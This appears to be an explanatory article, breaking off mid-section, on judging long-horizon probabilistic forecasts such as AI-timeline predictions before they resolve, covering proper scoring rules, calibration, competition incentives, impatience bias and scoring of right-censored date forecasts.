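# Evaluating long-horizon probabilistic forecasts before their outcomes are known

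## What does it mean to judge a forecast before its outcome is known?

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to an outcome nobody knows yet, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that some technology will exist before 2029. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, but forecasts about when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive can take years or decades to settle. People who want to act on those forecasts have to decide how far to trust them long before then.

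Two such forecasts appeared two weeks apart in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field "by 2030, but plausibly as early as next year". The second forecast came from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who discussed the same subject on Patel's podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040, which means he thinks it is about as likely to come before 2040 as after.

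Neither event has happened, so any judgment now about which forecast is better has to rest on something other than the outcomes. If no such AI exists by the end of 2030, Patel will have missed, but Erdil's median date will still be a decade away.

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good: consistency (it matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what then happens) and value (it helps people make decisions). People who ask whether a forecast is good usually mean its quality, which by definition can't be judged without an observation to compare the forecast with.

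### Turning an expectation into a question

The simplest kind of question to score is a yes/no question with a deadline, such as whether an event will happen before a given date. The forecaster answers with a probability. The question resolves when its outcome is known, and is open until then. The horizon is the time from the forecast to the question's resolution.

Patel's sentence has an event and a deadline but no probability. The deadline is also slightly ambiguous, since "by 2030" could mean by the first day of that year or the last. An earlier forecast of Patel's, which the Limitless Podcast summarised as a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, comes closer to the required form because it includes a probability. AGI is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, but someone still has to decide what counts.

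It can be hard to decide what would count as a forecast coming true. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, studied the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, vague wording was one of the main obstacles. A 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked by anyone with the measurements. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to check, because it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else.

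AI forecasters now try to avoid this by defining a milestone, a stated capability, and forecasting when it will first arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which they define as AIs that are better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of its arrival before 2028 at 35–65%. This forecast has a defined event and a deadline, but its probability range would have to become a single number before anyone could score it.

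Forecasters also choose different milestones, which makes their dates hard to compare. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that "timelines" may refer to the first system with some capability, to its effects in the physical world, or to the moment when human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Patel and Erdil, for example, forecast different milestones. An AI could equal the best expert in every field some years before anyone automates all human work, so both forecasts could prove accurate.

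Even Erdil's own figures do not obviously belong to one event. Besides the 2040 median, Patel reports that Erdil gives around 20% to an intelligence explosion, a runaway speed-up of AI research by AI, that yields AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives the same thing more than 50%. It is tempting to draw a curve through Erdil's 20% by 2029 and 50% by 2040, but the first number is about surpassing experts and the second about full automation. (In the conversation itself Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, so the number also depends a bit on which sentence one writes down.)

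A date forecast spreads probability over the possible dates of an event, so it answers the yes/no question of whether the event will happen by any given deadline. One example is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus. In one snapshot, its 1,499 forecasters had together put a quarter of the probability before 10 October 2026, half before 4 April 2030 and three quarters before 18 April 2038, with 1.7% left over for dates beyond 2199. They therefore gave a 75% chance that such a system would be devised by 18 April 2038. By late 2026 about 1,900 people had taken part, and Metaculus showed a current estimate of 15 April 2030.

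Forecasters can change their minds while a question is open, as Patel and Erdil have. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In an older episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he asked Erdil why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years. Such a revision is evidence of what the forecaster has learned or come to believe, but the new forecast is as unresolved as the old one. Scoring systems therefore need a rule about which version counts. Under the rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, every prediction counts in proportion to how long it stood, so a forecaster who revises a prediction on the last day keeps most of the score that the earlier one earned.

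### Scoring what has resolved

Calibration is one way to compare probabilities with outcomes once questions resolve. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Suppose a forecaster has said "30%" on 40 occasions. If 12 of those events (30%) happened, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If 24 happened, the forecaster should have been saying about 60%.

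Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical conclave of 100 cardinals, with a separate question about whether each will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the cardinals given 10% became pope, but those forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know who the next pope will be.

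Other measures score each forecast separately and then average. The oldest in common use comes from Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. In its usual modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% for an event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event had not happened, the score would have been 0.64.

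Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. In his worked example, ten forecasts covering three rainy occasions averaged 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. Saying 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21 on the modern scale, even though 30% was the right frequency, because it would not have distinguished the wet occasions from the dry ones. Similarly, in the conclave example, the forecaster who picked out front-runners has a better average Brier score (about 0.0085) than the one who gave everyone 1% (about 0.0099).

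The log penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

As with the Brier score, lower is better. For the 80% forecast of an event that happened, the log penalty is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. The two measures differ most on confident mistakes. No single Brier score can exceed 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit and is infinite for a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong. Metaculus, which uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, reports that a forecaster who says 99% and is wrong loses 4.6, and one who says 99.9% loses 6.9.

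Both measures are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

### What one outcome can show

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, and a forecaster whose 10% events never happened would be badly calibrated. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

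One outcome can still shift the odds between two forecasters, by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. Take the disagreement between Erdil and Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion before 2029, and put Erdil at 20% and Kokotajlo at 50%. This is how they would score:

| | Erdil (20%) | Kokotajlo (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.04 | 0.25 |
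| Log penalty if it happens | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Log penalty if it doesn't | 0.22 | 0.69 |

Kokotajlo gave the explosion a 50% probability, and Erdil gave it 20%. Someone who started with even odds on which number was right would move to about 71 to 29 in Kokotajlo's favour if the explosion comes, or about 62 to 38 in Erdil's favour if 2029 arrives without it. Either way, they would learn little from a two-year wait on such a big question. Kokotajlo and Erdil seem to see it this way too, since Patel reports them agreeing that the gap between their probabilities is not huge.

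Many outcomes together are much better evidence of a forecaster's accuracy than a single outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of 20 unrelated events, and seven of them happen. If 10% was right every time, seven or more would happen only about twice in a thousand such sets, so it's fair to conclude that the forecasts were too low. This is why Metaculus calls scores on individual questions "not very informative" and is interested only in totals over many questions. The events must be unrelated, or nearly so, because twenty questions that all depend on one election provide an amount of evidence closer to that from a single question.

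In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by then a probability of under 4%. They looked for faults in the model, which seems reasonable, but the surprise alone doesn't prove that there was one. A calibrated forecaster who makes 25 unrelated forecasts at 4% should expect one such surprise. The surprise would be stronger evidence against their model if a rival model had given the same speed-up 40%, because the odds would then shift towards the rival by a factor of ten. The outcome is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised if the true rate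 of overall progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

### What people judge instead

According to Paleka and colleagues, the gold standard for evaluating a forecaster is to collect forecasts on open questions, wait for the questions to resolve, and score the forecasts. For a forecast with a median of 2040, the wait could easily be 14 years and would yield only one outcome. People who have to decide sooner judge the forecast by something other than its outcome.

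Evaluators may look at the forecaster's track record, meaning their scores on questions that have already resolved. It could show how accurate the forecaster has been on questions of those kinds and horizons. According to Patel, Erdil expects that by next year AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both predictions should resolve long before 2040 and add to Erdil's track record.

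Evaluators can also check whether a forecast's probabilities contradict one another and how far they are from other forecasts of the same event. Someone who gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 40% chance before 2030 has made a mistake whatever happens, because anything that arrives before 2028 also arrives before 2030.

Finally, they may look at the method that produced the forecast. Some methods come with mathematical guarantees. If the proof's assumptions hold, a guarantee could limit how large the method's errors can get or ensure that they eventually shrink.

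## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee?

A proper scoring rule guarantees that forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they put on the actual outcome. Suppose someone forecasts whether a fair die will land on six. Reporting the honest probability, 1/6, scores 0.72 on average. Reporting 5% scores 0.80, and reporting 0% scores 0.83, so the forecaster gets a higher average score by exaggerating.

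Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports probability p. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score under q than p = q, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. A rule that always gives the same score is proper but not strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with first stating the idea clearly, in 1956.

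### Why honest reports score best

It takes only a little algebra to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. The forecaster thinks the event will happen with probability q, which would give a score of (1 − p)², and fail to happen with probability 1 − q, which would give p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), is the same whatever the forecaster reports. The term before it, (p − q)², is zero if p = q and positive otherwise, so a dishonest report makes the expected score worse by that amount. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.16 from reporting 80% and 0.17 from reporting 90%.

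The log penalty has an expected value of −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Subtracting the expected penalty for an honest report leaves an excess of

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the log penalty is strictly proper too. For the forecaster who believes 80% and says 90%, the excess is about 0.044.

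Both excesses are tiny for small errors. Forecasting 82% when the true probability is 80% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, so a forecaster has little incentive to work out which number is right. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a similar complaint about Metaculus's scoring system at the time. Everyone agreed that the system was proper, but its critics objected that a person could earn more points from a thousand careless forecasts than from one well-researched forecast.

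### Whose expectation?

The expected scores above are calculated from the forecaster's own belief. Someone who is convinced, without evidence, that a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving before 2030 will get the best expected score by saying 90%. The guarantee gives this person a reason to be honest, but it doesn't make the belief any better. Du (2020) points out in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that strict properness is a property of the formula and can be checked without data. We can therefore know today that a rule is proper for a question that closes in 2040 without knowing anything about how good the forecasts are.

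*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) uses the same algebra but takes the expectation over the true probability of the event instead of the forecaster's belief. A forecaster who reports the true probability then has the best expected score, which is why people can use proper scores to measure accuracy as well as to encourage honesty.

An expected score averages over every possible outcome, but each question resolves only once. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 80% while another says 90%. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.04. The worse forecast therefore has an 80% chance of scoring better on a single question. If the two forecasters kept disagreeing in this way, it would take roughly 170 independent questions before the more accurate one had a 95%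 chance of having the better total score.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, deal with this by putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' average scores. If the interval includes zero, they express no preference. That also seems right for AI forecasts, where an evaluator may have only a handful of resolved questions and be strongly tempted to name a winner.

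### Proper rules can disagree

Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who knows the true probability. In practice no forecaster knows it, and proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the disagreement can persist even with infinite data.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%. One forecaster says 0.1% and the other says 12%. This is how much worse each can expect to do than someone who says 5%:

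| Report | Excess Brier score | Excess log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |
| 12% | 0.0049 | 0.029 |

When the true probability is 5%, a forecast of 0.1% does better than one of 12% on the Brier score but much worse on the log penalty. The Brier score depends on the absolute gap between forecast and truth, which is 4.9 percentage points for the 0.1% forecast and 7 for the 12% forecast. The log penalty is sensitive to ratios, and 0.1% is too low by a factor of 50, while 12% is too high by a factor of only 2.4. Serafini and colleagues generalize the problem by showing that, for any event with a true probability below one half, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. *The problem with the Brier score* uses this kind of example to argue that the Brier score does not reliably pick the better of two forecasts.

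If an event's true probability is 5%, whether a forecast of 0.1% or 12% does more harm depends on how people use it. Suppose the event is a catastrophe, and a government will pay for a precaution if the forecast probability is above some threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) shows how to derive that threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If failing to prepare for a catastrophe that happens is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. The government should then act, but the 0.1% forecast would lead it not to. If failing to prepare is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the 12% forecast would lead the government to act when it shouldn't.

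The Brier score in effect averages over all possible thresholds, weighting each equally. More thresholds lie between 5% and 12%, where the higher forecast misleads, than between 0.1% and 5%, where the lower one does. The log penalty puts extra weight on thresholds close to 0% and 100%. For rare events with very high stakes, the low thresholds are the ones that matter, so the log penalty seems the better choice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) recommends it for seasonal forecasts of drought in the UK.

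The drawback of the log score is that a single surprise can dominate a forecaster's overall score. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions. Du would always include the log score in an evaluation, but a Brier score can be reported as well. Evaluators should choose their scoring rules before the questions resolve, since otherwise they could pick whichever rule favours the forecaster they like.

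The choice of rule matters less when events are common. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, rewarding each with a different proper rule, and tested them on 965 new questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the copy trained on the log score. The log-trained copy had the lower log penalty, 0.513 against 0.519. Differences that small can change with the random seed, and both copies did much better than the untrained model, whose Brier score was 0.1861. But the answer to 28.5% of the test questions was "yes", so the experiment shows little about how the rules would compare on one-in-a-thousand events.

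### What goes into a Brier score

An average Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the questions. Murphy worked out how to separate them in 1973. *Calibration in Context* (2026) writes the result as

average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The calculation groups forecasts that have the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, meaning the frequency across all questions. It is larger when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and it lowers (improves) the score. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate.

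This is how the scores of the two forecasters in the conclave example split up:

| | 1% for everyone | Front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Average Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The first forecaster states the base rate every time, and so has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The second forecaster is slightly miscalibrated but gains more from discrimination than it loses from miscalibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that every strictly proper score decomposes in a similar way, so this tradeoff is not specific to squared error.

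The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. If events happen 2% of the time, a forecaster who always says 2% gets an average Brier score of 0.0196. That looks much better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% for coin flips, but neither has shown any skill. Raw averages from different sets of questions therefore shouldn't be compared. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecaster should at least have a Brier score below the uncertainty term.

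Judging forecasters by their average score also gives them a reason to choose easy questions. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 should expect answering any question with a true probability between 20% and 80% to worsen that average, even if they know the probability exactly. Forecasters who care about their average would therefore avoid the most uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen suggest requiring everyone to answer every question, or replacing each missing forecast with the median of the other participants' forecasts.

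### Prizes for the top few

Under a proper scoring rule, honesty is the best strategy for forecasters who want the best expected score, but many want to beat their rivals instead. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and faces a rival who will report 90%. If the forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, so their chance of winning is 20%. If they report 95%, they win whenever the event happens, which raises their chance to 80%.

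Andrew Landgraf used this strategy to win a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, for forecasts of college basketball games. Landgraf modelled both who would win the games and what the other competitors would submit, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

The incentive to distort forecasts is greatest when there are few questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one forecaster knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, and 17.3% of the time when distorting the forecasts on two of the questions. After about ten questions, distorting the forecast on any one of them helped much less.

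One remedy is to award the prize by lottery. In Witkowski and colleagues' version, every entrant starts with the same chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how their score compares with the average of the others. The forecaster who believes 80% would then expect a 50.5% chance of beating the rival who says 90% if they report 80%, and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%. Honesty is again the best strategy, though only narrowly. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best in every case without some randomness.

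A single lottery can easily give the prize to a poor forecaster. One proposed remedy is to run a lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough unrelated questions, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) offers an alternative that elicits approximately honest forecasts and selects a nearly best forecaster. The number of questions it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. But halving the acceptable gap from the best forecaster requires about four times as many resolved questions, which long-range forecasting lacks.

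Since March 2024, Metaculus has used a simpler method. It compares each entrant's log scores with everyone else's, adds up the differences, and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. It calls this method "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters if a tournament has enough independent questions.

### When the timing depends on the outcome

A platform that uses a proper rule can also make the overall score improper by the way it averages scores over time. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem in 2021 on two forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. Both averaged a forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days a question was open. If the question resolved early, the average covered fewer days, so each day counted for more.

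In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves "no". A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards. If the event happens, those two weeks are the entire average, and the score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, they are only 2/52 of the average. The expected score is

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

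This is lowest when p is about 74%, so a forecaster who believes 10% does best to report 74%, even though the rule looks like an ordinary Brier score.

The fix is to always divide by the question's scheduled length, so that the first two weeks count for 2/52 in both cases. The best report is then 10% again. Metaculus does this by adding a score of zero for every day between an early resolution and the planned closing date, so someone who correctly predicts a Moon landing years before the deadline may get a surprisingly small score. Good Judgment, the company behind one of the two platforms, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised it during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but the other participants voted against changing the rule.

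Long horizons also delay rewards. If everyone has to wait until 2040 regardless of the outcome, the delay shrinks the value of every possible score by the same factor, so honest reporting is still the best strategy. But the reward for careful work shrinks too. Astral Codex Ten considers a prediction market that keeps traders' stakes in an index fund for a century. At 5% growth a year, the fund alone would multiply the money by 131. A trader who corrected a price that was 5% too low would end up with 138 times the original stake, but one who used the same effort to find investments that grew by 6% a year would end up with 339 times.

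Traders could instead sell once other people agreed with them, and collect a profit decades early. Their profit would then depend on a later forecast rather than the outcome, and this works only if relevant information arrives gradually.

The more serious problem is that some outcomes bring rewards sooner than others. If a question asks whether something will happen by 2040, people who say "yes" could be proved right next year, while people who say "no" have to wait for the deadline. One of the best forecasters on CSET-Foretell wrote that a "yes" on a question about antitrust lawsuits would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably take five years, by which time the points wouldn't matter.

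Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out how far this should shift an impatient forecaster's report. Let q be the forecaster's belief that the event will happen by the deadline, a the probability that it will happen early, and r the extra value of an early reward. The report with the best expected value is

(q + ar)/(1 + ar)

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 40% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and values early rewards 50% more than later ones. The forecaster's best report is then about 45%. Date forecasts also shift earlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely at any time in the next 20 years, and discounts future rewards by 5% a year. Under a proper score for date forecasts that pays out when the event happens, the best report has a median 7.6 years away instead of 10.

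Hoga and Lehmann then looked for this pattern among 202 Metaculus forecasters. They compared questions that resolve on a set date, such as elections, with questions where the event could happen at any time before a deadline. For events with a 30% chance, the average forecast was 32.9% on the first kind of question and 36.4% on the second. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two kinds of question and adjusted for topic.

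Impatience may not explain all of this. Half of the forecasts were made less than four months ahead. For impatience alone to raise a forecast from 32.9% to 36.4%, forecasters would have to value early points at least 17% more than points at the deadline, which is a lot over such short periods. Perhaps people also overestimate how soon things will change. Hoga and Lehmann reply that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, as impatience predicts. But a general tendency to expect change too soon would also produce that pattern, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The bias is worrying for AI timelines whatever its cause, since Hoga and Lehmann expect the effect of impatience to grow with the horizon.

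Larger rewards for later outcomes could cancel the effect, but the organisers would need to know how impatient each forecaster was. Correcting the forecasts afterwards would require a good estimate of the distortion. Removing the rewards would give forecasters less reason to be careful, and they could still gain a reputation when a bold prediction comes true early.

Hoga and Lehmann prefer to pay everyone on a fixed date, even if the event has already happened. An organiser could ask separately whether a milestone will have arrived by the start of 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2040, instead of asking when it will arrive. The answers would give a rough date forecast, and the first question would resolve twelve years before the last.

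## How much of a date forecast can be scored before the event happens?

Each year that passes without the event rules out some of the dates in a date forecast. Evaluators can already score the probability the forecaster put on those dates, but have to wait to score the rest.

If an event has not happened by the time of evaluation, the evaluator doesn't know when it will happen, or whether it ever will. Statisticians call this right-censoring. Medical researchers face the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive. They don't know how long those patients will live, but a patient's survival for five years is still evidence against a forecast of six months.

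### The penalty so far

Suppose nothing has happened by time t. The forecaster gave this some probability, by putting it on later dates or on "never", so we can apply the log penalty to it:

penalty so far = −ln P(not by t)

If the event happens in some later year, the probability that the forecaster gave to that year is P(not by t) multiplied by the probability of that year given that nothing had happened by t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

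full penalty = −ln P(not by t) − ln P(that year, given not by t)

The first part is settled at time t. The second can't be negative, so the penalty so far is a minimum for the final penalty. (Scores for exact dates use probability densities, which can exceed 1, so there the second part can be negative.)

Three hypothetical forecasters each expect the event's yearly probability to stay constant until it happens. Their median dates are 5, 15 and 40 years away.

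| Median | Yearly chance | P(not within 10 years) | Penalty after 10 years | Total if it happens in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 12.9% | 25% | 1.39 | 3.43 |
| 15 years | 4.5% | 63% | 0.46 | 3.56 |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 84% | 0.17 | 4.24 |

After ten years without the event, the forecast with the 40-year median has the lowest penalty. If the event then happens in year 11, the ranking reverses. Someone who began with equal probability on each of the three forecasts would, after the ten years, put 49% on the 40-year forecast and 15% on the 5-year one. After the event in year 11, they would put 19% on the 40-year forecast and 43% on the 5-year one.

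The 5-year forecaster wins, even though the event took more than twice as long as their median, because they gave 3.2% to year 11. The 40-year forecaster spread their probability over so many decades that year 11 got only 1.4%. The 15-year forecaster would have won if the event had come in any year from 13 to 34, and the 40-year forecaster would have won if it had come later.

While a question is open, a forecaster who puts more probability on later dates always has the lower penalty. Someone who says "never" has a penalty of zero until the event happens, when it becomes infinite. An evaluator who looks only at questions that are still open will therefore always favour the latest forecasts. The partial penalty is still proper if the evaluator fixes the ten-year mark in advance and will score the forecast whether or not the event has happened by then.

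The penalty so far also does little to separate forecasters who expect a long wait. Ten years without the event would shift the odds towards a forecaster with a median of 80 years, over one with a median of 40, by a factor of only 1.09. In the snapshot described earlier of the Metaculus question about the first general AI, forecasters had put a quarter of their probability before 10 October 2026. That date passed with the question still open, so the snapshot's penalty so far is −ln(0.75), or 0.29. A rival who had given 10% to the same period would have a penalty of 0.11, and the odds would have moved in the rival's favour by a factor of 1.2.

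Metaculus uses a similar calculation when an event happens after the last date a question covers. It doesn't collect forecasts of how the probability is spread beyond that date, so it scores only the total probability assigned to later dates, as if the question had been whether the event would happen after that date.

### Stopping the score at a cutoff

The log penalty depends only on the probability given to what happened, so it gives no credit for near misses. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives such credit by treating a date forecast as yes/no questions, one for every possible date, about whether the event will have happened by then, and adding up the Brier scores. The total is in units of time, and lower is better.

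To score forecasts of events that may not have happened yet, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, stop adding at a cutoff date τ:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − y(s))² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time s, and y(s) is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 otherwise. This is a threshold-weighted score, which gives each date a weight, in this case one before the cutoff τ and zero after it, so nothing after the cutoff enters the formula. The threshold-weighted log score uses the forecast's probability density if the event happens before the cutoff. Otherwise, the penalty is −ln P(not by τ).

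After ten years without the event, the forecasters with medians of 5, 15 and 40 years would have CRPS values of 2.56, 0.51 and 0.09 years. If the event came halfway through year 11, their full scores would be 3.0, 4.7 and 20.2 years, so the ranking reverses here too.

Taggart and colleagues, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, tested these scores on simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. Each product goes through three stages, which last three months, two months and one month on average, and fails at the end of the third. Five imaginary forecasters predict the failure dates:

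- Lucy knows only the overall distribution of failure times.
- Muli also knows how long the first stage took.
- Hannah knows how long the first two stages took.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but thinks the last stage is half as long on average as it really is.
- Omar knows what Hannah knows, but thinks the last stage is three times as long as it really is.

A sound score should put Hannah first and Muli ahead of Lucy. These were the average scores, in months:

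| | Only products that failed within 4 months | All products, 6-month cutoff | All products, 12-month cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy | 1.749 | 0.627 | 1.339 |
| Muli | 0.841 | 0.440 | 0.920 |
| Hannah | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.479 |
| Penny | 0.237 | 0.275 | 0.558 |
| Omar | 1.127 | 0.380 | 0.943 |

About 21% of the products failed within four months. If the evaluator scores only those, Penny ranks first, because she expects products to fail early and the scoring excludes the ones that didn't. Hannah ranks first if the evaluator scores every product up to either cutoff.

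Omar beats Muli with the 6-month cutoff and loses to him with the 12-month one. Both results are correct, because Omar's forecasts are better for dates up to about six and a half months and Muli's are better for dates beyond seven. The right cutoff depends on which dates matter to the user. Taggart and colleagues point out that these scores don't measure accuracy for people whose decisions depend on dates after the cutoff. For example, a government planning for 2045 would learn little from a score with a 2030 cutoff.

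A partial score can still be informative when the event usually hasn't happened. Taggart and colleagues also compared two systems that forecast when an Australian river would reach flood level within the next seven days. On more than 81% of the 665 occasions they issued forecasts, the river stayed below even the minor flood level for all seven days. One system still had a significantly better average score for minor floods, 3.29 hours against 3.74. However, people who forecast AI milestones have far fewer than 665 seven-day trials to learn from.

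A forecaster's score depends on how the cutoff is applied. The survival-CRPS stops at the cutoff for events that haven't happened, but counts all dates for those that have. With a two-month cutoff, it ranked Penny above Hannah. This score can penalize a forecaster for saying that an event might come after the cutoff, but never for saying that it will certainly have happened by some date after the cutoff. Forecasters can therefore improve their scores by claiming that any event still outstanding at the cutoff will happen immediately afterwards.

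A score for the part of a forecast before the cutoff should keep "later than the cutoff" as one of the possible outcomes, with its own probability. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2023), in *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, point out that if the part before the cutoff is instead rescaled to add up to 100%, the resulting scores are not strictly proper for that period. A forecaster who gave the event a 5% chance of happening within ten years could get the same score as one who gave it 90%, as long as they spread that probability over the ten years in the same way.

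### Forecasts that differ only after the cutoff

Suppose one forecaster has a median of 15 years and assumes a constant yearly chance, as before. A second forecaster agrees about the first ten years, but thinks that if the event hasn't happened by then, it never will. Both give the event a 37% chance of happening within ten years. If it doesn't, both have a penalty of 0.46 and the same CRPS up to that date. But the first forecaster then gives it about a 21% chance of happening in the next five years, while the second gives it no chance.

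Changing the scoring rule can't make up for missing observations. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) note in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* that if two forecasts imply the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could have observed, they must have the same expected score under any rule that uses only those observations. For example, if a medical study followed patients for two years, researchers can't use it to check a forecast of their chance of dying within five years without an assumption about how the risk changes after the second year.

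Forecasters can exploit a score that fills in the missing part with their own forecast's probabilities. Jonkers and colleagues tested five such scores on simulated data. In one of their four set-ups, they compared the true distribution with four forecasts designed to exploit the method, and three of the five scores ranked the true distribution last. An evaluator can use outside information to adjust for missing outcomes, but has to make the same adjustment for every forecaster.

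The evaluation date also has to be unrelated to the outcome, apart from any connection through what the forecasters already knew. A date fixed in advance meets this condition. The condition fails if an evaluator checks a set of AI forecasts because there has just been a breakthrough, or if a platform cancels questions once the events start to look unlikely.

### Why a median can be scored and a mean can't

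People often reduce a date forecast to a single date, usually the median or the mean. Of these two, only the median can be soundly scored while some events haven't happened yet.

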